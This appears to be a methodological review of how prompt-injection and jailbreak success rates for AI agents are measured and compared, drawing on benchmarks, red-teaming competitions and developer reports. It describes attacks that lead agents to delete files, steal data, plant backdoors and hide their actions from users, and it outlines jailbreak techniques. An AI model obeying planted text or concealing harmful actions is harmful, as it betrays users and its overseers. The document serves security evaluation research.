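WASP does not guarantee that the agent engages with the planted text. One of its user tasks is to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the attack. An agent that ignores the description scores as safe even though it never had to resist the attack. The study replaced the task with one in which the right comment depends on the description.

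*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) ensures the encounter in its main test by using scripted actions to put the agent on the page that contains the attack. The test pairs 9 user tasks, such as installing software with help from a forum, with 24 attacker goals on the user's computer. Each pair has four variants, for a total of 864 examples. Scripts check whether the attack succeeded, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent attempted the attacker's goal. Each example gets three runs and counts as a successful attack if at least one run succeeds.

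| Agent | Attempt rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 the attempt rate fell by 10 points and the success rate rose by almost 12, the same pattern as in the invented example. Success also depends on how difficult the attacker's goal is. No agent stole data through the file-sharing site or the forum, although GPT-4o attempted it in 73% of examples on the file-sharing site and 88% on the forum. Stealing data requires the agent to find, copy and upload files. Agents often succeeded at goals that take one command, such as deleting a file.

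### What happens as agents improve

Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the examples from the start of the user's task, so agents had to find the page themselves. They chose the 50 that had worked best against earlier agents, so high rates are to be expected. They sorted the outcomes by hand. The last column below is calculated from their counts and treats every unfinished or successful attack as an attempt.

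| Claude model | Never reached the content | Ignored it | Detected it | Tried and failed | Completed | Attempts, given encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 | 32/35 (91%) |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30/39 (77%) |
| Opus 4.5 (46 examples) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 | 39/44 (89%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25/50 (50%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate, 50%, for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted nearly every attack it encountered, but it often failed to reach the page or to finish the attacker's task. Opus 4.6 always reached the page, where it recognised half of the attacks and completed the rest. Opus 4.5, which came between them, had most of Opus 4.6's skill but little of its resistance, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time.

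More recent models often refuse at the first step. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in the same scaffold on nine simulated websites and measured how often the agent activated a planted button or link in runs where the attack appeared on the page. GPT-4o did so in 74.6% of these runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 69.1%, compared with 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Incompetence is unlikely to explain the low figures, since clicking a button is about the easiest thing a web agent does.

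The overall attack success rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, 9.7% and 15.2%, are higher than their engagement rates because the two kinds of rate are calculated over different sets of runs. The overall rate also includes attacks that add text to the user's request, which succeeded about a third of the time against both models. The engagement rate excludes those runs because they contain no planted button.

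Huang and colleagues also separate effects that last from effects that the agent undoes. They count an attack as successful only if its result is still in place when the run ends, and a separate check records results that appeared and then vanished. Across the eight models, agents engaged with 52.4% of pop-up attacks, but only 17.1% succeeded by this standard.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks with handwritten templates on two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which let an attacker revise each attack up to 64 times, reached success rates of 40.57% against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5 when the goal was only to change the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in the application, the rates were 7.90% and 28.52%. Success rates alone can't show whether those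 models are more careful about actions than about answers or whether the actions are harder to bring about.

Completion rates can also be low because the attacks are weak. *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated system for finding attacks, achieved its goals from start to finish in 86.7% of runs, against 20% for WASP's fixed templates on the same goals. The comparison favours MUZZLE, because the study chose goals for which MUZZLE already had a working attack. Even so, agents often completed these goals when the attack was worded differently, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the low rate with WASP's templates.

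Agents' execution errors still prevent some attacks. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build on requests that exploit flaws in web applications, which is a different threat from misleading screen content. Between 38 and 40 of 44 attacks still worked when an agent carried them out. Grok Build let slightly fewer through, but it also completed the fewest legitimate tasks, 76%. The study traced the difference to execution errors and found no sign that Grok Build selectively refused attacks.

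### Which stage should be the headline?

The completion rate is the better measure of how much damage a product does now. If an agent tries to delete a project and fails, the project is still there, and a rule can check that without interpreting the agent's reasoning. The completion rate also reflects safeguards outside the model, such as *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox that restricts what a browser agent may do. Its developers considered WASP's attacks too weak to test it, so they wrote a script that carries out the attacker's steps as if the agent were completely compromised. The attempt rate in such a test is 100% by design, so only the completion rate shows whether the sandbox works.

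A completion rate makes a clumsy agent look safer because it fails to finish the attacks it starts, and that advantage disappears when a more capable model is released. An attempt rate depends less on the agent's skill and more on whether planted text can redirect it. It also produces more events, which helps when completions are rare. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses WASP's intermediate rate as its measure of attack success, "erring on the side of caution", so an agent counts as compromised once it leaves the user's task.

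Attempt rates have their own problems. They depend on what counts as a first step, and WASP, RiOSWorld and RedTeamCUA all use a language model to decide. The step may be harmless, such as opening a settings page, and WASP's agents sometimes turned back after it. A more capable agent would not necessarily have finished the attack, because it might have noticed that posting a comment shouldn't require deleting a project. However, Huang and colleagues note that an agent that clicks and then gives up may already have reached an attacker-controlled page with more planted content.

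The attempt rate among runs where the agent encounters the attack seems the best choice for comparing backbone models or guessing how the next version of an agent will behave. The completion rate over all attacked runs is the best choice for estimating the present risk of a finished product. The encounter rate is a poor main figure to report because it mostly reflects navigation and where the attacker put the text, but converting between the other two rates requires it.

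### Utility under attack

Utility under attack, also called the success rate in attacked runs, is the share of those runs in which the agent completes the user's task. Researchers report it because an agent can get a perfect security score by doing nothing.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) notes that in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call software tools, an agent can carry out the attacker's request and then finish the user's task. Utility, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task, is therefore not the complement of attack success. Each run has one of four outcomes: the agent achieves only the user's goal, only the attacker's, both or neither. The user wants the first. Suppose one agent achieves both goals in 30% of runs and neither in 70%, while another achieves only the user's goal in 30%, only the attacker's in 30% and neither in 40%. Both have 30% utility and 30% attack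 success, but the first agent never achieves the user's goal without also achieving the attacker's. Publishing the counts for all four outcomes would make such agents distinguishable.

WASP shows how a completion rate of zero can mislead. In a scaffold meant to give web content the lowest authority, GPT-4o-mini completed none of the attacker's goals, but the judge found it diverted in 53.6% of cases, and it finished only 29.8% of the user's tasks. In another scaffold, the same model completed 2.4% of the attacker's goals, was diverted in 34.5% of cases and finished 75.0% of the user's tasks. The first scaffold seems safer by completion rate alone, but the model was diverted more often in it and was much less useful.

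In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the eight models completed 61.9% of tasks on average in clean runs and 44.4% under the adaptive attack.

### Zeros from agents that did not act

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model receives it. Models can read the image but are less likely to follow instructions in it. One of the models tested on AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt, even without the defence.

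The researchers inspected the runs and found that Haiku often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. They therefore told it in a prompt that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With this prompt, and the untrusted content still in text form, Haiku's rate was 1.5% against seven fixed attack templates and 97.6% against a large pool of attacks from automated search and human experts. The second figure covers a smaller set of banking tasks and counts a case if any attack in the pool worked.

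The fixed templates still hardly worked with the new prompt, so most of Haiku's rise to 97.6% came from stronger attacks rather than from reduced caution. The new prompt did make the low score easier to interpret, because an attacker has little to redirect when the agent isn't making payments.

Asking before completing a payment is also sensible behaviour, and in real use it may stop an attack. But a test usually has nobody to answer, so the run ends and the attack counts as a failure, even though a real user might have told the agent to go ahead. Liao and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent Operator on 50 examples run from the start. Its requests for approval and safety warnings stopped 33 of them, and its attack success rate was 10%. When the researchers simulated a user who approved everything, the rate was 42%.

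An attack success rate can even be 0% because the model never received the input. In a test with long documents, Zhang and colleagues put each document into a single tall image. Haiku's attack success rate was 0% and its utility 14%, because Anthropic's interface rejected many of the images as too large. After the researchers split the documents into pages, the attack success rate was still 0% but utility was 99%. Only the paged version is evidence about how Haiku responds to the attacks.

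### Strict and relaxed success

Zhang and colleagues score results on AgentDojo in two ways. Strict success requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account does not count. Relaxed success also includes attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing details. The table gives both rates for the seven fixed templates, counting a case as a success if any of them succeeds.

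| Model | Text: strict | Text: relaxed | Image: strict | Image: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 86.2% | 41.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 95.4% | 49.2% | 55.4% |

The gaps are much smaller than those in WASP or RedTeamCUA. A tool-calling agent can often achieve the attacker's goal with one call, so it has fewer chances to fail partway than a computer-use agent, which may need a dozen clicks. Relaxed success is also a narrower measure than WASP's intermediate rate, because it requires an attempt at the harmful action itself, not just a departure from the user's task.

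The choice between strict and relaxed scoring still affects how good the defence looks. For GPT-5.4 mini, images cut strict success by 74% in relative terms and relaxed success by 62%. Part of the difference may come from misread characters. If the model miscopies an account number from an image and sends the money to a stranger, strict scoring counts this as a successful defence, even though the model obeyed the attacker and the user lost the money. Relaxed scoring counts it as a successful attack, but an agent like Haiku under the default prompt still scores zero by either criterion whenever it puts off the payment.

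## How attempts are counted and combined

Several of the rates in the last section pool more than one attempt. Zhang and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of seven templates worked, and Liao and colleagues counted an example if any of three runs worked. Adding attempts raises such a rate even if the agent stays the same, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the percentage or compare it with another one.

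### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. Its examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the argument also applies to agents.

Suppose jailbreak T succeeded in 65% of its tests and jailbreak C in 40%. T did better in those tests, but calling it the better jailbreak is a claim about requests that nobody tested, and the two percentages are only evidence for that claim. Medical researchers have the same problem when 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. They want to know about future patients, so they use the observed rates to estimate two rates they can't observe. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity the estimand.

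Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand for attacks through a probabilistic threat model with three components: a criterion for success, a distribution of attacker goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as which model they can practise on. Researchers must also state how they combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Changing any of these changes the estimand, even if researchers still call the result an attack success rate.

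Comparing two rates is then meaningful if two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands would tell us something about safety or the strength of the attacks. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity requires that each rate measure its own estimand accurately. A judge that mislabels runs or a badly chosen set of goals can violate this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier jailbreak study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted, so a high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

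Some comparisons are valid even when the number of attempts differs. If agent A is misled in 50% of scenarios on a single attempt, and agent B in only 20% of the same scenarios after ten attempts at each, A is more vulnerable, because nine more attempts could not lower A's rate. The comparison is unreliable when the agent or attack with the higher rate also had more attempts.

### One response against 392

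Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that sampled far more responses per request for one attack than for the other. A jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% on harmful requests to the model Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, an established rival. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The comparison used 49 settings and drew eight responses with each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. GCG refines a string of characters at the end of the request over 500 steps. Its 31% is based on a single response per request, generated with the final string.

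The 89% therefore comes close to measuring how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, whereas the 31% measures how often a single response is. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison closer by testing 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its run and counting a request as a success if any of them works.

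They also reran the experiment on 100 requests with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses in each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% in nearly all settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 was harmful rose as the settings became more random. Most of the effect came from combining certain settings with many tries, whereas the original study had concluded that the settings themselves make models more vulnerable.

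Simply repeating a request can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate attack. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks reported that 31% of its unmodified requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat with one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge and about 50 tries. Anyone who reports a best-of-*k* rate for a new attack on an agent could run the equivalent check by repeating a simple planted text *k* times without changing it.

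### The best-of-k formula

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

best-of-*k* rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. That chance rises to 50% after 69 attempts, 63.4% after 100, 86.6% after 200 and 98% after 392, the number in the Generation Exploitation study. The same agent facing the same attack can therefore have a one-shot rate of 1% and a best-of-392 rate of 98%.

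The formula holds for a single scenario with a fixed *p*, but not for a whole benchmark where *p* is the average over scenarios of different difficulty. There, each scenario *i* has its own *p*ᵢ, and the best-of-*k* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. The table shows four invented agents, each tested on 100 scenarios.

| Chance of success per attempt | One-shot rate | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
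|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in all 100 scenarios | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% in 10 scenarios, 0% in 90 | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% in 2 scenarios, 0% in 98 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% in 10 scenarios, 0% in 90 | 5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The first three agents have the same one-shot rate, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 63 scenarios against one of them and in 2 against another. Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario where the attacker has already succeeded or never can. They help where the chance of success on each attempt is small but not zero. For this reason, putting the average *p* into the formula overstates the best-of-*k* rate whenever difficulty varies between scenarios and attempts are independent.

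Which agent is safer can also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. On a single attempt, the agent in the last row looks five times as vulnerable as the one in the first row. After 100 attempts, however, the agent in the first row has failed in six times as many scenarios as the one in the last row.

Uneven difficulty also explains the results of the experiment with Llama 2. Settings with more randomness made success less likely for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 rate rose as more requests gained some chance of success.

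### Attempt-by-attempt figures from developers

The simple formula overestimates the published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, especially over many attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, close to the reported figure, and 99% with 100, which is 36 points too high.

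VentureBeat mistakenly presented these three figures as results in coding environments. They are the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts that Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.5 system card for Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark of tool-using agents by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan selected the attacks from a large competition because they worked on several models. Anthropic's coding test used a different attacker and allowed up to 200 attempts. When the model could reason at length before answering, attacks in that test succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

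The mistake carried over into VentureBeat's comparison table, where the row for success at one attempt in coding lists 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. The 4.7% is the ART figure, the 89% comes from outside firms' tests of GPT-5 before a patch, and the 5% is o1's rate for producing malicious code. VentureBeat warns in the same article that developers' figures differ in attack surface, number of attempts and success criteria, and this row is an example.

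A simple pattern of uneven difficulty reproduces the ART results. Suppose 37% of the scenarios never fail and the other 63% fail with a chance of 7.5% per attempt. The expected rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly those reported. Other patterns would fit as well. Some attacks may also be near copies of each other, so that an agent which resists one usually resists the next, which would also make the rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts. The data can't show whether any of the remaining 37% of scenarios would fail within 1,000 attempts.

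Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives the results for two rivals on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 12.6% with one attempt to 87.8% with 100, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 12.5% to 92%. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.1 grows from 8 to 25 percentage points, consistent with VentureBeat's statement that its advantage compounds over repeated attempts. But the lead shrinks as a ratio, since GPT-5.1 fails 2.7 times as often as Opus 4.5 with one attempt and 1.4 times as often with 100.

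For computer use, Anthropic tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks from one attempt to the next. The safeguards in the table are extra protections outside the model.

| Model and reasoning mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1 attempt, safeguards | 200 attempts, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
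| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% | 0.32% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended | 14.2% | 85.7% | 9.1% | 92.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 28.4% | 85.7% | 18.9% | 92.9% |

Every figure for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. If so, the 28.6% rate means attacks succeeded in four of them. The one-shot rate of 0.71% can't come from 14 single runs, so it is presumably an average over many attempts at each scenario. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, independent attempts with a 0.71% chance of success would have succeeded in about 76% of them within 200 tries, rather than 28.6%. Opus 4.5 in standard mode therefore seems to be vulnerable in only a few scenarios, even against an attacker that could learn.

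Comparing the two kinds of rate also shows that extended reasoning and safeguards help Sonnet 4.5 against an attacker who gets one try but are nearly worthless against one who gets hundreds. Extended reasoning halved the one-shot rate but made no difference after 200 attempts, by which point the attacker had broken 12 of the 14 scenarios with or without it. Safeguards cut the one-shot rate by a third, but after 200 attempts the attacker had broken one more scenario with them than without them.

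Claude Opus 4.6, the successor model, did much worse than the zeros in the first row. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 attempts (57.1% with safeguards). In coding, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 may be weaker than Opus 4.5 at resisting attacks on a graphical interface, but the attacks may also have been stronger, since Anthropic had announced in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger ones for this test.

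More recent attack success rates are lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 as a browser agent, across 129 scenarios. In a general prompt injection test by Gray Swan, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is probably also more resistant than Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 33.6% after ten attempts in a separate test, since Opus 5 faced more attempts and still did better. But the size of the improvement depends on whether the two tests used equally strong attacks.

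### A competition with 271,588 attempts

The largest public source of such data is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the Gray Swan competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that call software tools, 15 coding agents and 8 computer use. Competitors saw the models under random names, so they couldn't pick a target by reputation. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters outside the model.

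Each scenario began with a finished conversation that led up to the planted text, so every attack reached the model. The competitor wrote the text, saw how the agent responded, and then decided whether to submit the attack for judging. With exact duplicates removed, the data contain 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The study uses the rate per attempt, which counts every unsubmitted attack as a failure. This is reasonable as long as competitors recognised their own successes.

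An attempt usually had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as calling a certain tool or clicking a certain element. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always concealment, meaning that the message revealed neither the planted instruction nor the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Two of the 41 scenarios used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so those seven didn't require concealment.

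The concealment rule lowers the rates considerably, and by different amounts for different models. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the program's check, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which yields its reported rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that passed the first check also passed the second, so its reported rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus when counting actions alone, and 17 times when concealment was also required. The action rates are probably underestimates, because competitors had little reason to submit an attack after seeing the agent disclose it.

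The published rates cover 37 of the 41 scenarios, excluding four from a pilot round. The contrast between these two models, the most and least robust in the competition, depends heavily on the denominator.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Successes when replaying past successful attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

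The share of scenarios with at least one success is a kind of best-of-*k* rate, where *k*, the number of attempts per scenario, is very large and varies between scenarios. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario on average. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 35% did. Either some scenarios were much harder than others or competitors concentrated their attempts on a few, and probably both happened. Gemini received about 19,600 attempts, which gave it more chances to fail in every scenario, but at an attack success rate of 8.5%, it would very likely have failed in nearly all of them after far fewer attempts.

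The share of attempts that succeed estimates the chance that a random attempt from this particular crowd succeeds, so it would fall if more beginners joined and rise if experts reused their best texts more often, even if the models stayed the same. The 50 most active competitors accounted for about 88% of the activity. Competitors could reuse a successful text in other scenarios with small changes, and each version counted as a new attempt. One competitor wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. However, differences in how many people attacked each model are unlikely to explain the ranking. Most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers showed no clear relation to the success rate.

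The study describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, because competitors knew more than real attackers normally would. Competitors did have that advantage, but the rates understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. The 0.5% averages the experts' best texts with everyone's failed experiments, and an expert who started with a proven text would succeed more often.

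For computer use alone, 3.13% of attempts succeeded across the models that could read screenshots. Gemini's rate was 16.2%, almost twice its rate in tool use. Opus 4.5 also did worse in computer use, at 1.1% against 0.6% in tool use. These rates come from only eight scenarios, but an overall rate based mostly on tool use and coding still shouldn't be used to estimate the computer-use rate.

### Replaying attacks that once worked

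After the competition, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two new ones. The success rates were much higher than in the competition. Much of the increase comes from rerunning only attacks that had already succeeded.

Suppose competitors write 1,000 attacks on one agent. A hundred of them work half the time, and the other 900 work once in 100 tries. The first round produces about 50 successes from the good attacks and 9 from the poor ones, a rate of 5.9%. The researchers keep those 59 and replay them on the same agent. About 25 succeed again, a rate of 43%. The agent has not changed, but 85% of the attacks in the new set are good ones, compared with 10% before. In general, if *p* is the chance that an attack works,

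replay rate = average of *p*² / average of *p*

which is never below the original average. The replay rate is also well short of 100%, because some attacks only got lucky the first time, and even the good ones fail half the time. The competition data show both effects. Attacks often failed when the researchers replayed them on the very model they had beaten.

The replay set also affects the comparison between models because it includes the attacks that had already beaten each model, and there were more of these for vulnerable models. There were 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 for Opus 4.5. The 2.5% attack success rate against Opus represents about 67 successes. The study reports that at least half of the attacks that had already beaten each Claude model worked again, so at least 22 of those 67 were repeats. Without them, the rate for Opus would be at most 1.7%. The ranking also changed between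 the competition, where Gemini was by far the most vulnerable model, and the replay, where Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse.

Attacks transferred far more often from robust models to weak ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study suggests that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while weak models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks that fail elsewhere.

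That may be so, but selection would produce much the same pattern without any deeper weakness. If attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance, an attack that beats the most resistant model is strong and will beat most of the others, while one that beats a weak model could be strong or weak. The 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 also came from only 13 of the 37 main scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier to attack on any model, which gave the attacks an advantage unrelated to their wording. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenarios would remove this second advantage.

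CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses the same asymmetry. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped design the analysis, so its post interprets the same data and is not independent confirmation. CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers keep adapting to particular targets. The transfer results support this. A test assembled from attacks on weak models will yield a low rate on a strong model, regardless of how often a determined attacker could succeed.

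The competition's public data set is an extreme case. To avoid spreading working attacks, the organisers released only 95, all of which had succeeded against Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed-source model. A developer who ran them against one of those closed models would find a success rate near zero. That result would be almost no evidence of the model's security, because the organisers chose attacks that had already failed against it.

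### Giving every attacker the same budget

One way to make success rates comparable is to fix the number of attempts in advance. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks by giving every attack the same budget of *B* calls to the target model. It reports ASR@*B*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within that budget. Every response counts as a call, including refusals, responses from exploratory rounds and each of several responses returned together. The paper counts calls to the target because every attack needs them and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can't measure the computing power a closed model uses.

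When compared this way, 11 existing attacks ranked differently depending on the call budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, in which a language model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Reporting only one of these budgets would have hidden the change in ranking, so He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of calls.

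Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still require different amounts of computation and human labour. ReNeLLM, the attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, averaged 3.9 per request and succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five models. It needed so few because a second language model repeatedly rewrote each prompt beforehand. He et al. therefore count calls to the attacker's own model separately, and they acknowledge that neither count covers the human labour of writing templates. Fixed templates also make success rates harder to compare. The target models ran without randomness, so sending the same template twice would have gained nothing, and an attack with eight templates had nothing new to try after eight calls. He et al. report its rate at that point, next to rates after 100 calls for other methods.

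The protocol needs adjusting for computer-use agents, which may call their backbone model dozens of times in a single run. An attacker cannot control the number of calls but can vary the planted text and how many times an agent reads it, so complete runs seem a better unit than model calls.

The right number of runs depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of people once each, with a state that tries thousands of variations on one target. A seller who plants text in a product description resembles the phisher. If each agent that reads the text has a 1% chance of being misled, that one-shot rate is enough to calculate that an average of one in 100 agents will be misled. The best-of-100 rate of 63% is the chance that at least one of the 100 will be.

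A best-of-*k* rate better describes an attacker who can keep sending new emails to the same person's agent. He et al. argue that rate limits and account bans make repeated attempts difficult, which is true when the target runs on a company's servers. An attacker who can run the same agent privately, for instance because its underlying model has open weights, avoids these limits and bans. They can test thousands of texts and plant only the best. The victim's agent may then read that text just once, so the relevant figure is how reliably the chosen text works when replayed.

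## Errors in judging runs and uncertainty from small samples

Even when studies count attempts in the same way, the rates they report can be misleading. The judge (the rule, model or person that decides whether the attacker succeeded in a run) gets some runs wrong. A benchmark also contains only some of the scenarios an agent might face, and a different selection would have produced a different rate. Testing more scenarios reduces the error from this selection but not the error from misjudged runs.

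### Four kinds of judge

Preset rules, such as AgentHazard's rule on actions, miss anything their designers did not foresee. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested text that imitates a model's own reasoning. In its first experiment, the attacker asked a chatbot for customer records that the chatbot had to protect, and a program counted a success whenever a complete value from the database appeared word for word in the output. The program would miss a leak of all but one digit of an account number. The success rate also depends on which parts of the output the program checks. In about a fifth of the 629 runs with a leak, the value appeared only in the model's reasoning, which users often don't see. Leaving those runs out would lower the rate from 10.5% to 8.3%.

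Other rules check only the final state of the system. The research group Epoch AI reviewed such checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, and found some too strict and others too lax. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires a time of noon on both days, which the request doesn't mention. Another asks the agent to zoom out a little, but the check accepts any reduction, even to an impractical 10%. In a test of attacks, a final-state check can also miss harm that the agent covers up, for example if the agent emails a file and then deletes the sent message.

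A language model can judge runs that no simple rule fits, but only from the evidence it receives. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave five models a task and the final screenshot and asked whether the agent had completed it. The best two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the official verdict 91% and 89% of the time on a set of macOS tasks, but only 77% and 79% on OSWorld. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can detect a changed setting that the screenshot doesn't show. Some of the disagreement may also come from mistakes in OSWorld's checks.

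People who read whole transcripts can recognise an attack that succeeded by an unexpected route. For their second experiment, Illendula and colleagues had all 1,200 transcripts reviewed by hand. The agents' task was to summarise a document containing planted text, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's whole objective. To plant a backdoor, for instance, the agent had to commit the altered code and push it to the shared repository. Hand review is slow, and careful readers can disagree about what counts as a success. Measuring a reader's error rate also requires a second person to label some of the same runs without seeing the first verdicts.

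### What 93.75% agreement can hide

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with human labels. The benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks that an agent should question or stop because the request is harmful in context, ambiguous or impossible. The tasks involve no attacker, but the judge works much like those in attack studies. It reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the accessibility tree from each step, then decides whether the agent intended the undesired act and whether the agent completed it. Three of the researchers labelled 48 runs and settled differences by majority vote. On each question, the judge agreed with their labels in 45 of the 48 runs (93.75%).

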